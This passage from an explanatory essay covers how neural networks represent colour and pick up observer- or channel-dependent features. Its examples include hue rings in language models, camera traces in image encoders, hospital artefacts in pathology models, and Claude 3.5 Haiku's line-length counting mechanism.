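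GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely linked to vision. How closely a scale was linked to vision explained about 70 percent of the differences in improvement between scales, but only 26 percent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the models surely differed in other ways too. Although pictures have no taste, the gap between model and human agreement on the taste scale fell from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4.

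These results do not conflict with the ring of hues. Someone can know that orange is between red and yellow without being able to say how strongly people experience a flower by smell. Xu and colleagues did not test colour separately, but they suggest that people can learn colour concepts through language, whereas concepts of movement rely more on having a body. The models date from 2023, so their scores may be a poor guide to present models. Still, the contrast between scales suggests that text conveys some facts about the senses much better than others.

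### Colour from neighbouring pixels

A model that learns from images might seem to get closer to colour as it is in the world. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared the two routes as part of their argument that different models are converging on one representation of reality. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs and counted how often colours *A* and *B* appeared within four pixels of each other. From these counts they computed

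log [*P*(*A*, *B*) / (*P*(*A*)*P*(*B*))],

which is high when two colours are neighbours more often than chance would predict. They treated a high value as a short distance and arranged the colours in three dimensions to fit. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface, so the shades of a single tomato would end up close together.

For text, Huh and colleagues arranged 20 colour words by the distances between their embeddings in two language models. They avoided the linear map that Abdou and colleagues had used because they thought it distorts distances and easily overfits so few words. After rotating and scaling the layouts to fit CIELAB, they judged that images and text recover roughly the same arrangement as human perception. They made this comparison by eye and gave no score for the match.

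Even a perfect match would not show that the arrangement is independent of people. Digital cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of cone, and engineers design the filters to produce pictures that look right to people. Huh and colleagues grouped the pixel values into cells so that numerical distances between them could not influence the result. But two surfaces that gave the camera the same values had become one colour before any counting began. Human vision therefore influenced both the text and the photographs, which makes the two sources less independent than they seem.

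Models that learn from both images and text also arrange hues in a ring. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 100 evenly spaced hues from a standard computer colour wheel and found that the models' internal states for them formed a distorted loop, with the greens crowded together. The paper attributes the crowding to language, since English speakers call all of those hues "green". But equal steps on that wheel do not look equally large to people, and many of its greens look much alike, so the crowding could reflect human colour perception as well as vocabulary. Comparing the models' distances between hues with CIELAB distances would help to separate the two explanations.

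### A fact about people

A text-trained model that represents hues in a circle has learned something about human colour vision, whose structure does not depend on who studies it. A colour-blind psychologist could reconstruct the hue circle by asking hundreds of people which of three paint samples is the odd one out, and so could a psychologist with a bird's colour vision.

People, like cities and stars, are part of the world outside the model. The same ring is therefore observer-relative when taken as a feature of tomatoes, but world-structured when taken as a feature of human vision. Steven Byrnes made a similar point about the spinning dancer when he said that a model is accurate only *of* something in particular.

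One reply is that the model has learned only how people talk about colour. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested five text-only models and one that also takes images, using colour descriptions in up to ten languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarities among colours inside the models matched those in the perceptual colour space CIELAB with scores of only about 0 to 0.2, while the same model's similarities in two languages matched each other with scores of 0.15 to 0.7. They infer that the models share a geometry of colour language across languages, rather than a geometry of colour perception.

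The gap between those scores exaggerates the difference, partly because a model's own quirks count towards agreement when it is compared with itself. For example, Spanish and Portuguese both use the word "verde" for green, and agreement between languages was usually highest in the earliest layer, where shared pieces of words matter most. Many of the descriptions, such as "shark skin" and the French for "girlfriend", also say little about colour. In one dataset, English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41 against CIELAB, while the other English ones reached 0.07 to 0.10.

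Probes also found more colour information than one might expect from the similarity scores. One probe distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy using the sixth layer of Mistral 7B. Loyola and colleagues argue that a layer's match with CIELAB predicts how well such probes perform, and they report a correlation of 0.70 for one model and dataset. However, across all the measures, tasks and models they tried, only 15 of 120 correlations were statistically significant, where about 6 would be expected by chance.

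How people talk about colour depends on how they see it, though the reply also assumes that the two are separate. People call both tomatoes and blood red because they look alike. If everyone had Dalton's eyes, people would presumably write about colours differently, and a model trained on their writing would arrange colours differently. Similarly, the ring of months came from the seasons, even though the model learned about the seasons only from text.

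People's colour words don't always match what they see. White wine is yellow, and red hair is closer to orange. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words matched CIELAB less well when they occurred more often in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". They also found that warm colours matched better than cool ones. Earlier research had found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. Text may therefore contain more detail about reds than about blues, more because of people's interests than because of the cones in their eyes.

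So the models seem to have learned the order of the hues, which follows human vision, and finer distances that depend a good deal on usage. Russian offers a further test because it has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has only "blue". If a feature tracks naming, the gap between the two shades should be wider when the model processes Russian text, whereas if it tracks how the shades look, the gap should be nearly the same in both languages. Loyola and colleagues also suggest causal interventions as future work. If moving a model's state for a paint sample round the ring changed its prediction of which samples people would confuse, that would be good evidence that the model uses the ring as information about human sight.

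### A camera with different sensors

The formula for cone signals also applies to a camera, with its sensors' sensitivities in place of *s*ᵢ. It suggests that a network trained on pictures from a camera with two kinds of sensor, rather than three like the human eye, should learn a line of hues with grey in the middle, like the one Dalton's eyes would have produced. With four kinds of sensor, the network should have enough information to learn a sphere of hues, although it may not use all of it if the scenes vary little in the extra dimension.

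Three sensors with unusual sensitivities would still allow a ring of colours, but the surfaces that share a place on it would change. Living leaves reflect infrared light strongly and many green paints do not, so a camera with an infrared channel could separate a leaf from a painted copy that looks the same to people. A network trained only on that camera's pictures should put the two in different places.

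Such a feature would reliably signal a real difference between surfaces, so it would not be a channel artefact like the yellow cast of the apple shed's camera. It would be relative to an observer, in this case the camera. This is closer to Locke's original case than the language models are, because the feature would be defined by the system's own sensors.

Captions written by people should change the result. To predict the word "green", the network would have to learn to ignore the infrared difference between the leaf and the paint, but it might keep that difference for other purposes. It could then recover the human colour circle even with sensors unlike human eyes, as long as they preserved the differences that people see. If the camera gave red and green apples identical signals, captions could not restore the distinction, though the network might still predict from a fire engine's shape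 that it is red.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a comparison that fits this prediction. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's judgements of colour similarity. CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, seemed to come closest to the fine detail of the human judgements. But its pictures came from ordinary cameras, which already imitate human cones. A stricter test would train two networks on the same infrared pictures, one with captions and one without, and check which one grouped the leaf with the paint.

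## Traces of cameras and laboratories in image models

An infrared camera would change which real differences between surfaces a network could learn. Ordinary cameras, photo-editing software, and the dyes and scanners used in medical laboratories also add marks that don't correspond to anything in the scene. Features that track these marks are the clearest known channel artefacts.

### The colour fringes of a lens

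Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, wanted a network to learn about objects from 1.3 million unlabelled photographs. They cut two small patches from a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. This is easy for someone who recognises a cat's nose in one patch and its ear in the other, so they expected the training to produce features for cats and other objects.

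"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) trained a network to predict the position of one patch of a photograph relative to another. The network could find an easy solution by using lines that continue from one patch into the next, so the researchers left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. Even so, when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar, some matches had nothing in common except that they came from the same part of their photographs.

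The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends light of different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this makes the green part of the picture a little smaller than the red and blue parts. If it is 0.2 percent smaller, the green part of an edge 1,000 pixels to the right of the centre shifts 2 pixels to the left, and the green part of an edge 500 pixels above the centre shifts 1 pixel down. The shift leaves a thin green and magenta fringe that depends on where the edge lies in the photograph. A network that uses these fringes to locate both patches can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

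To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to find the position of a single patch in a photograph. It was not very accurate overall, but on the tenth of photographs where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321. The remaining advantage may come from ordinary regularities, such as the sky usually being at the top.

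They removed the colour difference by treating each pixel as a list *p* of its red, green and blue values and subtracting the part that lies along the direction *a* = (−1, 2, −1):

*p*′ = *p* − (*p*·*a* / *a*·*a*) *a*.

A greenish fringe pixel with the values (100, 160, 100) becomes (120, 120, 120), which is grey. But a pixel from a green leaf with the same values becomes the same grey, so this repair also discards some information about the object. Replacing two of the three colours with random noise worked about as well.

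*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) later supported this diagnosis. It describes a second network that learns to make small changes to pictures that make such puzzles harder. For the patch puzzle, this network mainly altered the colour fringes at high-contrast edges. For a similar jigsaw puzzle, it altered broad areas of colour near the borders of the picture, which suggests that networks solve the jigsaw partly by matching colours between neighbouring pieces.

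The fringe feature matches something in the world, namely a patch's distance from the centre of the lens's image. Everyone would measure that distance alike, and the network tracked it well in some photographs. So the feature resembles a primary quality, but of the camera's view of the cat rather than of the cat.

### Forty-seven encoders

Modern networks keep traces of cameras too. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into an embedding for other programs to use. Twenty-four learned to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, 11 learned from pictures with category labels, and 12 learned from pictures alone.

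They first altered ordinary pictures in ways that people often cannot see, such as compressing each picture at one of six settings or sharpening it by one of three amounts. They then trained a linear classifier, a simple kind of probe, to identify the setting from the embedding. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time for compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would be right 17 to 33 percent of the time. The interpolation method, which software uses to fill in pixels when it resizes a picture, was the hardest to identify.

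Camera settings are harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras. Someone with a long lens is probably more likely to photograph birds, so a classifier could guess the lens by recognising a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the settings the cameras had recorded. They blanked out the middle 95 percent of each picture, leaving a frame about three pixels wide at the edge of a typical input, so the encoders could no longer recognise the subject. No photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could not succeed by learning one person's habits.

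Even the narrow frame contained information about the camera. Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time, but the classifier was right more than 20 percent of the time with every caption-trained encoder. Scores were higher with the whole picture visible. Ramos and colleagues suggest this is because subjects and cameras are correlated, though a whole picture also contains many more pixels with traces of the camera.

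They also tested six encoders with the whole picture visible, to see whether a photograph's nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or not. With equal numbers of each, an encoder that ignored the camera would score about 50 percent. CLIP scored 70 percent for the ten nearest neighbours, so camera traces affect which pictures it treats as similar. Some of this effect could still come from what people photograph with their phones.

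| What the encoder learned from | Compression, sharpening and resizing | Camera manufacturer, with 95% of the picture hidden | Ten nearest neighbours from the same kind of camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | Best encoders above 80% | All above 20%, some above 30% | 59–70% |
| Pictures with category labels | High for many encoders, mostly of one design | Some below 20% | 53–57% |
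| Pictures alone | Generally the lowest | None above 30% | 54–58% |

### When a trace helps and when it harms

A trace could be easy to detect but have no effect on how useful an encoder is. To test whether traces affect classification, Ramos and colleagues gave each test picture the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the training set. They varied which training pictures shared the test picture's compression or other processing. In the table, the test picture shows an apple.

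| Setup | Training pictures of apples | Other training pictures | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Same processing as the test picture | Same | Baseline |
| All different | Different | Different | Usually slightly lower |
| Apples the same | Same | Different | Higher |
| Others the same | Different | Same | Lower |
| Random | Mixed | Mixed | Usually slightly lower |

In a simplified example, a difference in fruit adds 4 to the squared distance between two embeddings, and a difference in compression adds 5. The test picture shows an apple. If all the training pictures have a different compression from the test picture, the apples are at 5 and the pears at 9. Every distance has grown by the same amount, so the apples are still nearest. But if only the apples have a different compression, they are at 5 and the pears at 4, so the classifier mislabels the test picture as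 a pear. If only the pears have a different compression, the apples are at 0 and the pears at 9, so the compression trace helps the classifier.

This matters because many robustness tests process all the test pictures differently from the training pictures. An encoder can do well on such a test and still fail when the processing is correlated with the label. Such a correlation could arise if most of the apple pictures came from one website and most of the pear pictures from another.

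Compression had the largest effect on accuracy, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained with captions were the most sensitive to this processing, and those trained on pictures alone were the least. Ramos and colleagues reprocessed the same pictures each time, so only the processing could have caused the changes in accuracy.

### One scene, two cameras

Unlike compression, the choice of camera cannot be changed after a photograph is taken, so Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs of the same objects and scenes, one with a smartphone and one with an older digital camera. They shot each pair from the same angle, without flash, and with automatic exposure and colour balance.

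Given a photograph of a scene, the encoders had to find another of the same scene, taken with a different kind of camera, among photographs of other scenes. Some encoders were almost always right when the photographs of other scenes also came from that different kind of camera, but every encoder did worse when they came from the same kind as the search photograph. Accuracy could drop from nearly perfect to below 85 percent, so an encoder sometimes ranked a different scene from a similar camera above the same scene from a different camera.

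The paired design is a good example of how to separate an object from its channel. In a collection like Flickr, two photographs from different cameras usually show different scenes, so a difference between their embeddings could come from the camera or the scene. Each pair shows the same scene, so the difference must come mainly from the camera. Locke makes the same comparison when he considers porphyry in the light and in the dark. The distractors add the opposite comparison, with the same camera and different scenes. The search then shows whether the camera or the scene affects the embeddings more.

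The pairs do not show whether the trace comes from a smartphone's lens, its sensor, or the software that brightens and sharpens the picture. An older camera may also take in slightly more or less of the scene than a smartphone.

Differences in training may help explain why encoders keep such traces. Networks that learn from pictures alone usually see copies of the same picture with altered colours, blurring or cropping, and training rewards them for treating the copies alike. Caption-trained encoders usually see less heavily altered pictures. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with changes to colour and blur, it kept much less information about processing, and that information had much less effect on recognition. Information about cameras also fell, but less consistently. Alterations can't be the whole explanation, because some SigLIP encoders keep relatively little information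 about compression despite training without heavy alterations.

### Hospitals in tissue samples

Traces of the channel can do more harm in medicine. To examine tissue under a microscope, a laboratory cuts it into thin slices and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which colours much of the rest pink. A scanner turns each slice into a very large digital image. Researchers have trained general-purpose networks, known as pathology foundation models, on millions of patches from these images, and others build cancer diagnosis tools on these models. Laboratories cut, stain and scan differently, so their slides look slightly different even when the tissue is similar.

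de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five cancer types. Each cancer type came from a different organ, so telling the types apart was the same as telling breast from colon, liver, lung or stomach. They looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space and calculated a robustness index:

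*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

where both counts are totals over all the patches. A neighbour that shares both counts in both.

Suppose there are only two patches with five neighbours each:

| | Same type, same hospital | Same type, other hospital | Other type, same hospital | Neither the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
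| Patch B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Five neighbours share the patch's cancer type and seven share its hospital, so *R* = 5/7, or about 0.71. A value below 1 means that the hospital has more influence than the cancer type on which patches are close together.

Only the Virchow2 model scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Phikon-v2 was therefore less robust than the original Phikon.

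de Jong and colleagues say that the index would approach infinity for a model that ignored the hospital completely, but this is not quite right. Such a model would still have neighbours from the same hospital by chance. In their data, if all of a patch's neighbours had its cancer type and the hospitals were mixed at random, about a quarter would share its hospital, so the index would be about 4. Virchow2 was still a long way from that.

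They also trained logistic regression, a simple kind of probe, to predict the hospital and the cancer type from a patch's embedding. With Phikon-v2, it predicted the hospital correctly 99.3 percent of the time and the cancer type 83 percent. Even with Virchow2, the figures were 95.7 and 78.6 percent. Virchow2's higher index therefore means that information about the hospital has less influence on which embeddings are nearest neighbours, not that the information is missing.

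The hospital a patch came from also helped to explain mistakes. De Jong and colleagues tested this using only breast and colon cancer, which all five hospitals had supplied. They classified each patch by its neighbours and, when the answer was wrong, checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital had no effect on the embeddings, about 20 percent should have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbours did. Logistic regression can give less weight to unhelpful parts of an embedding, but it tended to misclassify the same patches.

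### A larger test, and what the index leaves out

De Jong joined a larger group that turned this work into a public benchmark called PathoROB. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) applied it to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. The benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work. Classifiers identified the hospital with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. One model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

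PathoROB uses a new version of the robustness index. It ignores neighbours that share both the tissue class and the hospital, since they could be close for either reason, and neighbours that share neither. The index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same class from other hospitals and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. In the example of two patches, SO is 2 and OS is 4, so RI = 2/6, or about 0.33. A score of 1 would mean that biology always wins. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher.

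Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that this version leaves out many patches. If none of a patch's nearest neighbours is of either informative kind, the patch has no effect on the score. On one of the benchmark's datasets, Camelyon, which contains lymph nodes with and without breast cancer, only 10 to 46 percent of patches counted, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from each patch until they find five neighbours of each kind, and compare the average distances:

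margin = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO).

If a patch's average distance is 0.2 to the right tissue from other hospitals and 0.3 to the wrong tissue from the same hospital, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which was also the median for Virchow2 on Camelyon. But the margin was zero or negative for 13 percent of patches with Virchow2 and 99 percent with another model, Hibou-L.

Using features from each of the 20 pathology models, simple classifiers distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93 to 99 percent accuracy and identified the hospital with 91 to 100 percent accuracy. They also identified the hospital 91 percent of the time using features from DINOv2, which was trained on everyday pictures rather than pathology slides, so a network doesn't need specialised medical training to pick up the differences between laboratories.

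Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on sets of patches in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with lower margins generally lost more accuracy, so the embeddings' geometry helps predict which models will lead to shortcuts.

Other tests are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports controlled tests that varied the stain and scanner for soft-tissue tumours. Several of the models still performed well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

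### Training the hospital away

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues tried to remove the influence of stains and scanners from ten existing models by training them a little further. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, but the original Phikon only from 0.48 to 0.63.

Before the extra training, clusters of Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches partly matched the hospitals the patches came from, but did not match the division between tumour and normal tissue at all. Afterwards, the clusters mostly matched the tissue type and hardly matched the hospitals. The five hospitals were not part of the extra training, so the improvement was not limited to laboratories included in it.

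The models also did slightly better on medical tasks overall. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on tasks that use whole slides from 54.9 to 56.6. Not every model improved on every task, though Filiot and colleagues describe the result as an improvement without a trade-off. H0-mini got worse on a set of benchmarks for small patches, and GenBio-PathFM's average correlation with gene activity fell by 0.002. Five models got better at predicting HER2 status, which helps doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer, and five got worse.

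Experiments by Filiot and colleagues also suggest that a scanner's effect is partly a simple feature. When they plotted one model's embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners, the points formed clouds with similar shapes in different places, as if each scanner had added its own constant to every embedding. They think that correcting the final embedding, for example by subtracting this constant, would remove only part of the effect, because the extra training also changed the model's earlier layers, where it made matching the same tissue across scanners much easier.

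*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a paper from November, criticises the July preprint for not describing the training method. It presents an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses the same collection of tissue under 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. At each step, the model receives patches from 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch from one combination, it has to pick out the patch from the same place among all 900 from the other. Because those 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, neither can help the model choose, and it has to rely on the tissue. In its basic form, training tries to make

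exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/0.07)

as close to 1 as possible, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch *i* and candidate *j*. If the right candidate has a similarity of 0.9 and its only rival 0.8, the value is about 0.81.

SPECTRA raised the index for all seven models in the paper, mostly to about 0.9. It also improved each model's gene-activity predictions on average. However, several models' confidence estimates became less reliable, and in one dataset slightly fewer of a patch's neighbours belonged to its class. A different approach leaves the foundation model unchanged and penalises the diagnostic model built on it for being sensitive to technical differences. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that this improved robustness and accuracy in experiments with 27,042 slides.

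As the case of Virchow2 showed, though, a higher index does not prove that the hospital's trace has gone.

### An artefact for one question and evidence for another

A feature that can be used to identify the right hospital 99.3 percent of the time carries accurate information about hospitals. A laboratory could use it to return a box of unlabelled slides, just as an investigator could use a similar feature to find out which camera took a photograph. Ramos and colleagues suggest that CLIP's sensitivity to cameras and processing may explain why it is useful for detecting AI-generated pictures.

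As with the spinning dancer, whether a feature is an artefact depends on the question. Hospitals and scanners are as real as tumours, and the network's activity carries information about all of them. A feature for the scanner is an artefact when the question is about the tumour, but it is still a reliable sign of the scanner. It may even pass the tests of structural match, changing the object and causal use if the researcher takes the scanner as the object.

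The distinction between features of the object and features of the channel depends on the purpose, but it is not arbitrary. If a doctor asks whether a patch of a slide contains cancer, the answer should not change when another machine scans the same slide. Once the purpose determines what counts as the object, it is a matter of fact which features depend on the object and which depend on the channel, in this case the scanner. A pattern that people cannot see could still belong to the object.

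Stains make the distinction less tidy because tissue is almost colourless without them. The dye reveals the object as well as altering its appearance. Cancerous nuclei often take up more haematoxylin and look darker, but a laboratory that stains more heavily will also produce darker nuclei. In a simplified model,

darkness = uptake by the nucleus × strength of the stain.

An uptake of 3 with a strength of 2 gives the same darkness as an uptake of 2 with a strength of 3. A network that ignored darkness would avoid the laboratory's influence but lose a possible sign of cancer. It would do better to estimate the stain's strength from the rest of the slide and correct for it, as in the example of the two hands. The network needs some information about the laboratory to do this.

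### When hospitals treat different patients

The distinction is harder to apply when the channel and the object go together in the data. Suppose hospital A supplies only tumours and hospital B only normal tissue. Let *t* be 1 for a tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and let *h* be 1 for hospital A and 0 for B. A network might have a feature

*f* = *αt* + *βh*.

In these data, *t* and *h* are always equal, so *f* = (*α* + *β*)*t*. A pure tumour feature (*α* = 1, *β* = 0) and a pure hospital feature (*α* = 0, *β* = 1) therefore have the same value for every patch. Neither more patches with *t* = *h* nor a better probe would distinguish them. This resembles the problem of rotated features, except that here tumour patches from hospital B would solve it, because for them *f* = *α*.

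The Cancer Genome Atlas, the large public collection behind much of this research, has a similar problem in its labels. Each site code stands for one institution's cases of one type of cancer, so identifying the code also identifies the cancer type. De Jong and colleagues avoided this by choosing institutions that had contributed several types. In other data, even the parts of the channel may vary together. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Those slides can show that a model separates the hospitals, but not whether the scanner is the reason.

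When hospital and tumour status are partly correlated, their features can be separated, but doing so can discard useful information. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of patches, and 80 percent of those from A and 20 percent of those from B contain tumours. A perfect tumour feature would then predict the hospital correctly 80 percent of the time. An engineer who removed everything that helped predict the hospital would therefore remove the tumour feature too.

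PathoROB's designers avoid this problem by balancing the number of patches from each class and hospital. But they can only balance what they have labels for. One hospital's patients may be older than another's, for example, or have more advanced cancers. Two tumours from that hospital might look alike for biological reasons, and the benchmark would count the similarity as a fault. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that the label "centre" combines several sources of variation.

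De Jong and colleagues expect medically relevant properties, such as cancer risk, to correlate with the hospital, because hospitals treat different groups of patients. They therefore doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without bias. Filiot and colleagues are more hopeful, based on their results. They think the directions for scanners and stains are mostly a nuisance, and that removing them makes the biology easier to read.

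Both views can be right, because hospitals differ in more than their scanners. In Phikon-v2's original embeddings, the three Camelyon hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while the two with other scanners each formed their own. This suggests that much of the difference between hospitals came from the scanners rather than the patients. SPECTRA's training images show the same or neighbouring slices of tissue, just as the paired photographs showed the same scene, so its training doesn't directly reward a model for ignoring differences between patients.

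However, scanning one slice on several machines does not test the effects of earlier steps, such as how a laboratory preserves and cuts the tissue. To include these steps, researchers could divide samples from the same tumours between two laboratories and let each prepare, stain and scan its share as usual. Two pieces of a tumour are never identical, but assigning the pieces at random would keep biological differences from consistently favouring either laboratory.

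## How a language model tracks line length, and when it gets it wrong

People can see the layout of the text that language models learn from, but the models cannot. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, does this. They traced most of the steps from the tokens to the line break, which makes it easier to find where a mistake comes from.

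### Eight characters left

The main example is a sentence about engineers choosing a chemical element. Its first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but the line already has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, one over the limit. The right prediction is therefore a newline, the token that starts a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

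A person can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on a line, but a language model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last newline, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

The model also has to infer the limit from earlier lines. The first line is 49 characters long, so the limit is at least 49. The second line begins with "the", which would have brought the first line to 53 characters, so the limit is at most 52. Even a model that counted perfectly could not be certain from these lines that "aluminum" would not fit. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

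Gurnee and colleagues also broke ordinary prose into lines with limits from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every limit.

### Adding up the tokens

The counting depends on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. It then combines information from these tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's activity.

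Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a single imaginary head. It gives each token since the last newline a weight of *α* and leaves the rest of its weight on the newline, which contributes nothing. Each token contributes an amount proportional to its length *ℓ*. After *j* tokens, the head's output is

*α*(*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ⱼ),

which is *α* times the number of characters in the line. Because the weights cannot add up to more than 1, this works only for lines of up to 1/*α* tokens. If *α* is 0.05, for example, the longest line it can handle has 20 tokens.

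In Haiku, several attention heads together estimate the number of characters in the line so far, and each is most useful for a different part of the line. One first-layer head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, while its output indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. Once the line has about eight tokens, the head attends only to recent tokens and its output indicates about 40 characters, because tokens average about 5 characters including spaces. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

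### Why the count lies on a curve

The simplest way to store a count is as a position on a straight line. A linear probe seems to support this, since it can read the count from Haiku's early layers with an *R*² of 0.985. Another set of probes, which classify the count as one of 150 possible values, has a typical error of 5 characters.

But a good linear readout does not show that the states lie on a line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activity separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions held 95 percent of the variation among them. (The curve also ripples, for much the same reason as the ring of months.)

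One advantage of a curve is resolution. On a straight line, neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, so the state for 150 would have to be far larger than the state for 1. A curve can bend back on itself, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all the states stay about the same size.

A curve also lets the model compare the count with the limit. An attention head compares two states by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. If the count and the limit were single numbers, the head would just multiply them. A count of 42 with a limit of 50 would give 2,100, and so would a count of 35 with a limit of 60, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 25.

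Now suppose that the count and the limit are points on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a limit of 50 is at 100. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the two points coincide. For a count *i* and a limit *k*, the comparison gives

cos(2°(*i* + 8 − *k*)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the limit is.

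Haiku has attention heads that do this with its more complicated curves. The newline at the end of each line carries that line's width, and the current token carries the count so far. Before rotation, the best-matching points on the two curves have a similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. After the rotation, the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore gives the newline more weight as the line approaches its limit.

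One such head is not enough to determine how many characters are left in the line, because its output can be the same on both sides of its peak. Gurnee and colleagues found that one head gave similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Haiku combines about three heads with different rotations, and their sum distinguishes all the relevant distances.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Haiku's states for these two lengths vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so they act like the two coordinates of a point on a graph. With 8 characters remaining, the point for "aluminum", which takes up 9 with its space, falls on one side of a straight boundary, and the point for "tin", which takes up 4, falls on the other. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average states and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break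 and one where it should not, it ranked them correctly 91 percent of the time.

### Replacing 42 with another number

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether Haiku uses the curve by removing the dimensions that contain it from the activity of one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. This is better evidence than the drop in accuracy Chen and colleagues found when they pushed the internal states for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, because the damage occurred almost entirely where the explanation predicted.

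They then changed the count in the aluminum sentence. If *a* is the activity at the end of the line and *μ*ᵢ is the average activity for a count of *i*, they replaced *a* with

*a* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*ᵢ

for a range of values of *i*. They made a matching change to the token before it, so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution for the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

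Other models have a similar feature, though often a weaker one. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes tests on 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9 percent of the newlines correctly, and a probe read the count from its eleventh layer with an *R*² of 0.87. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7 percent, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text matters more than model size.

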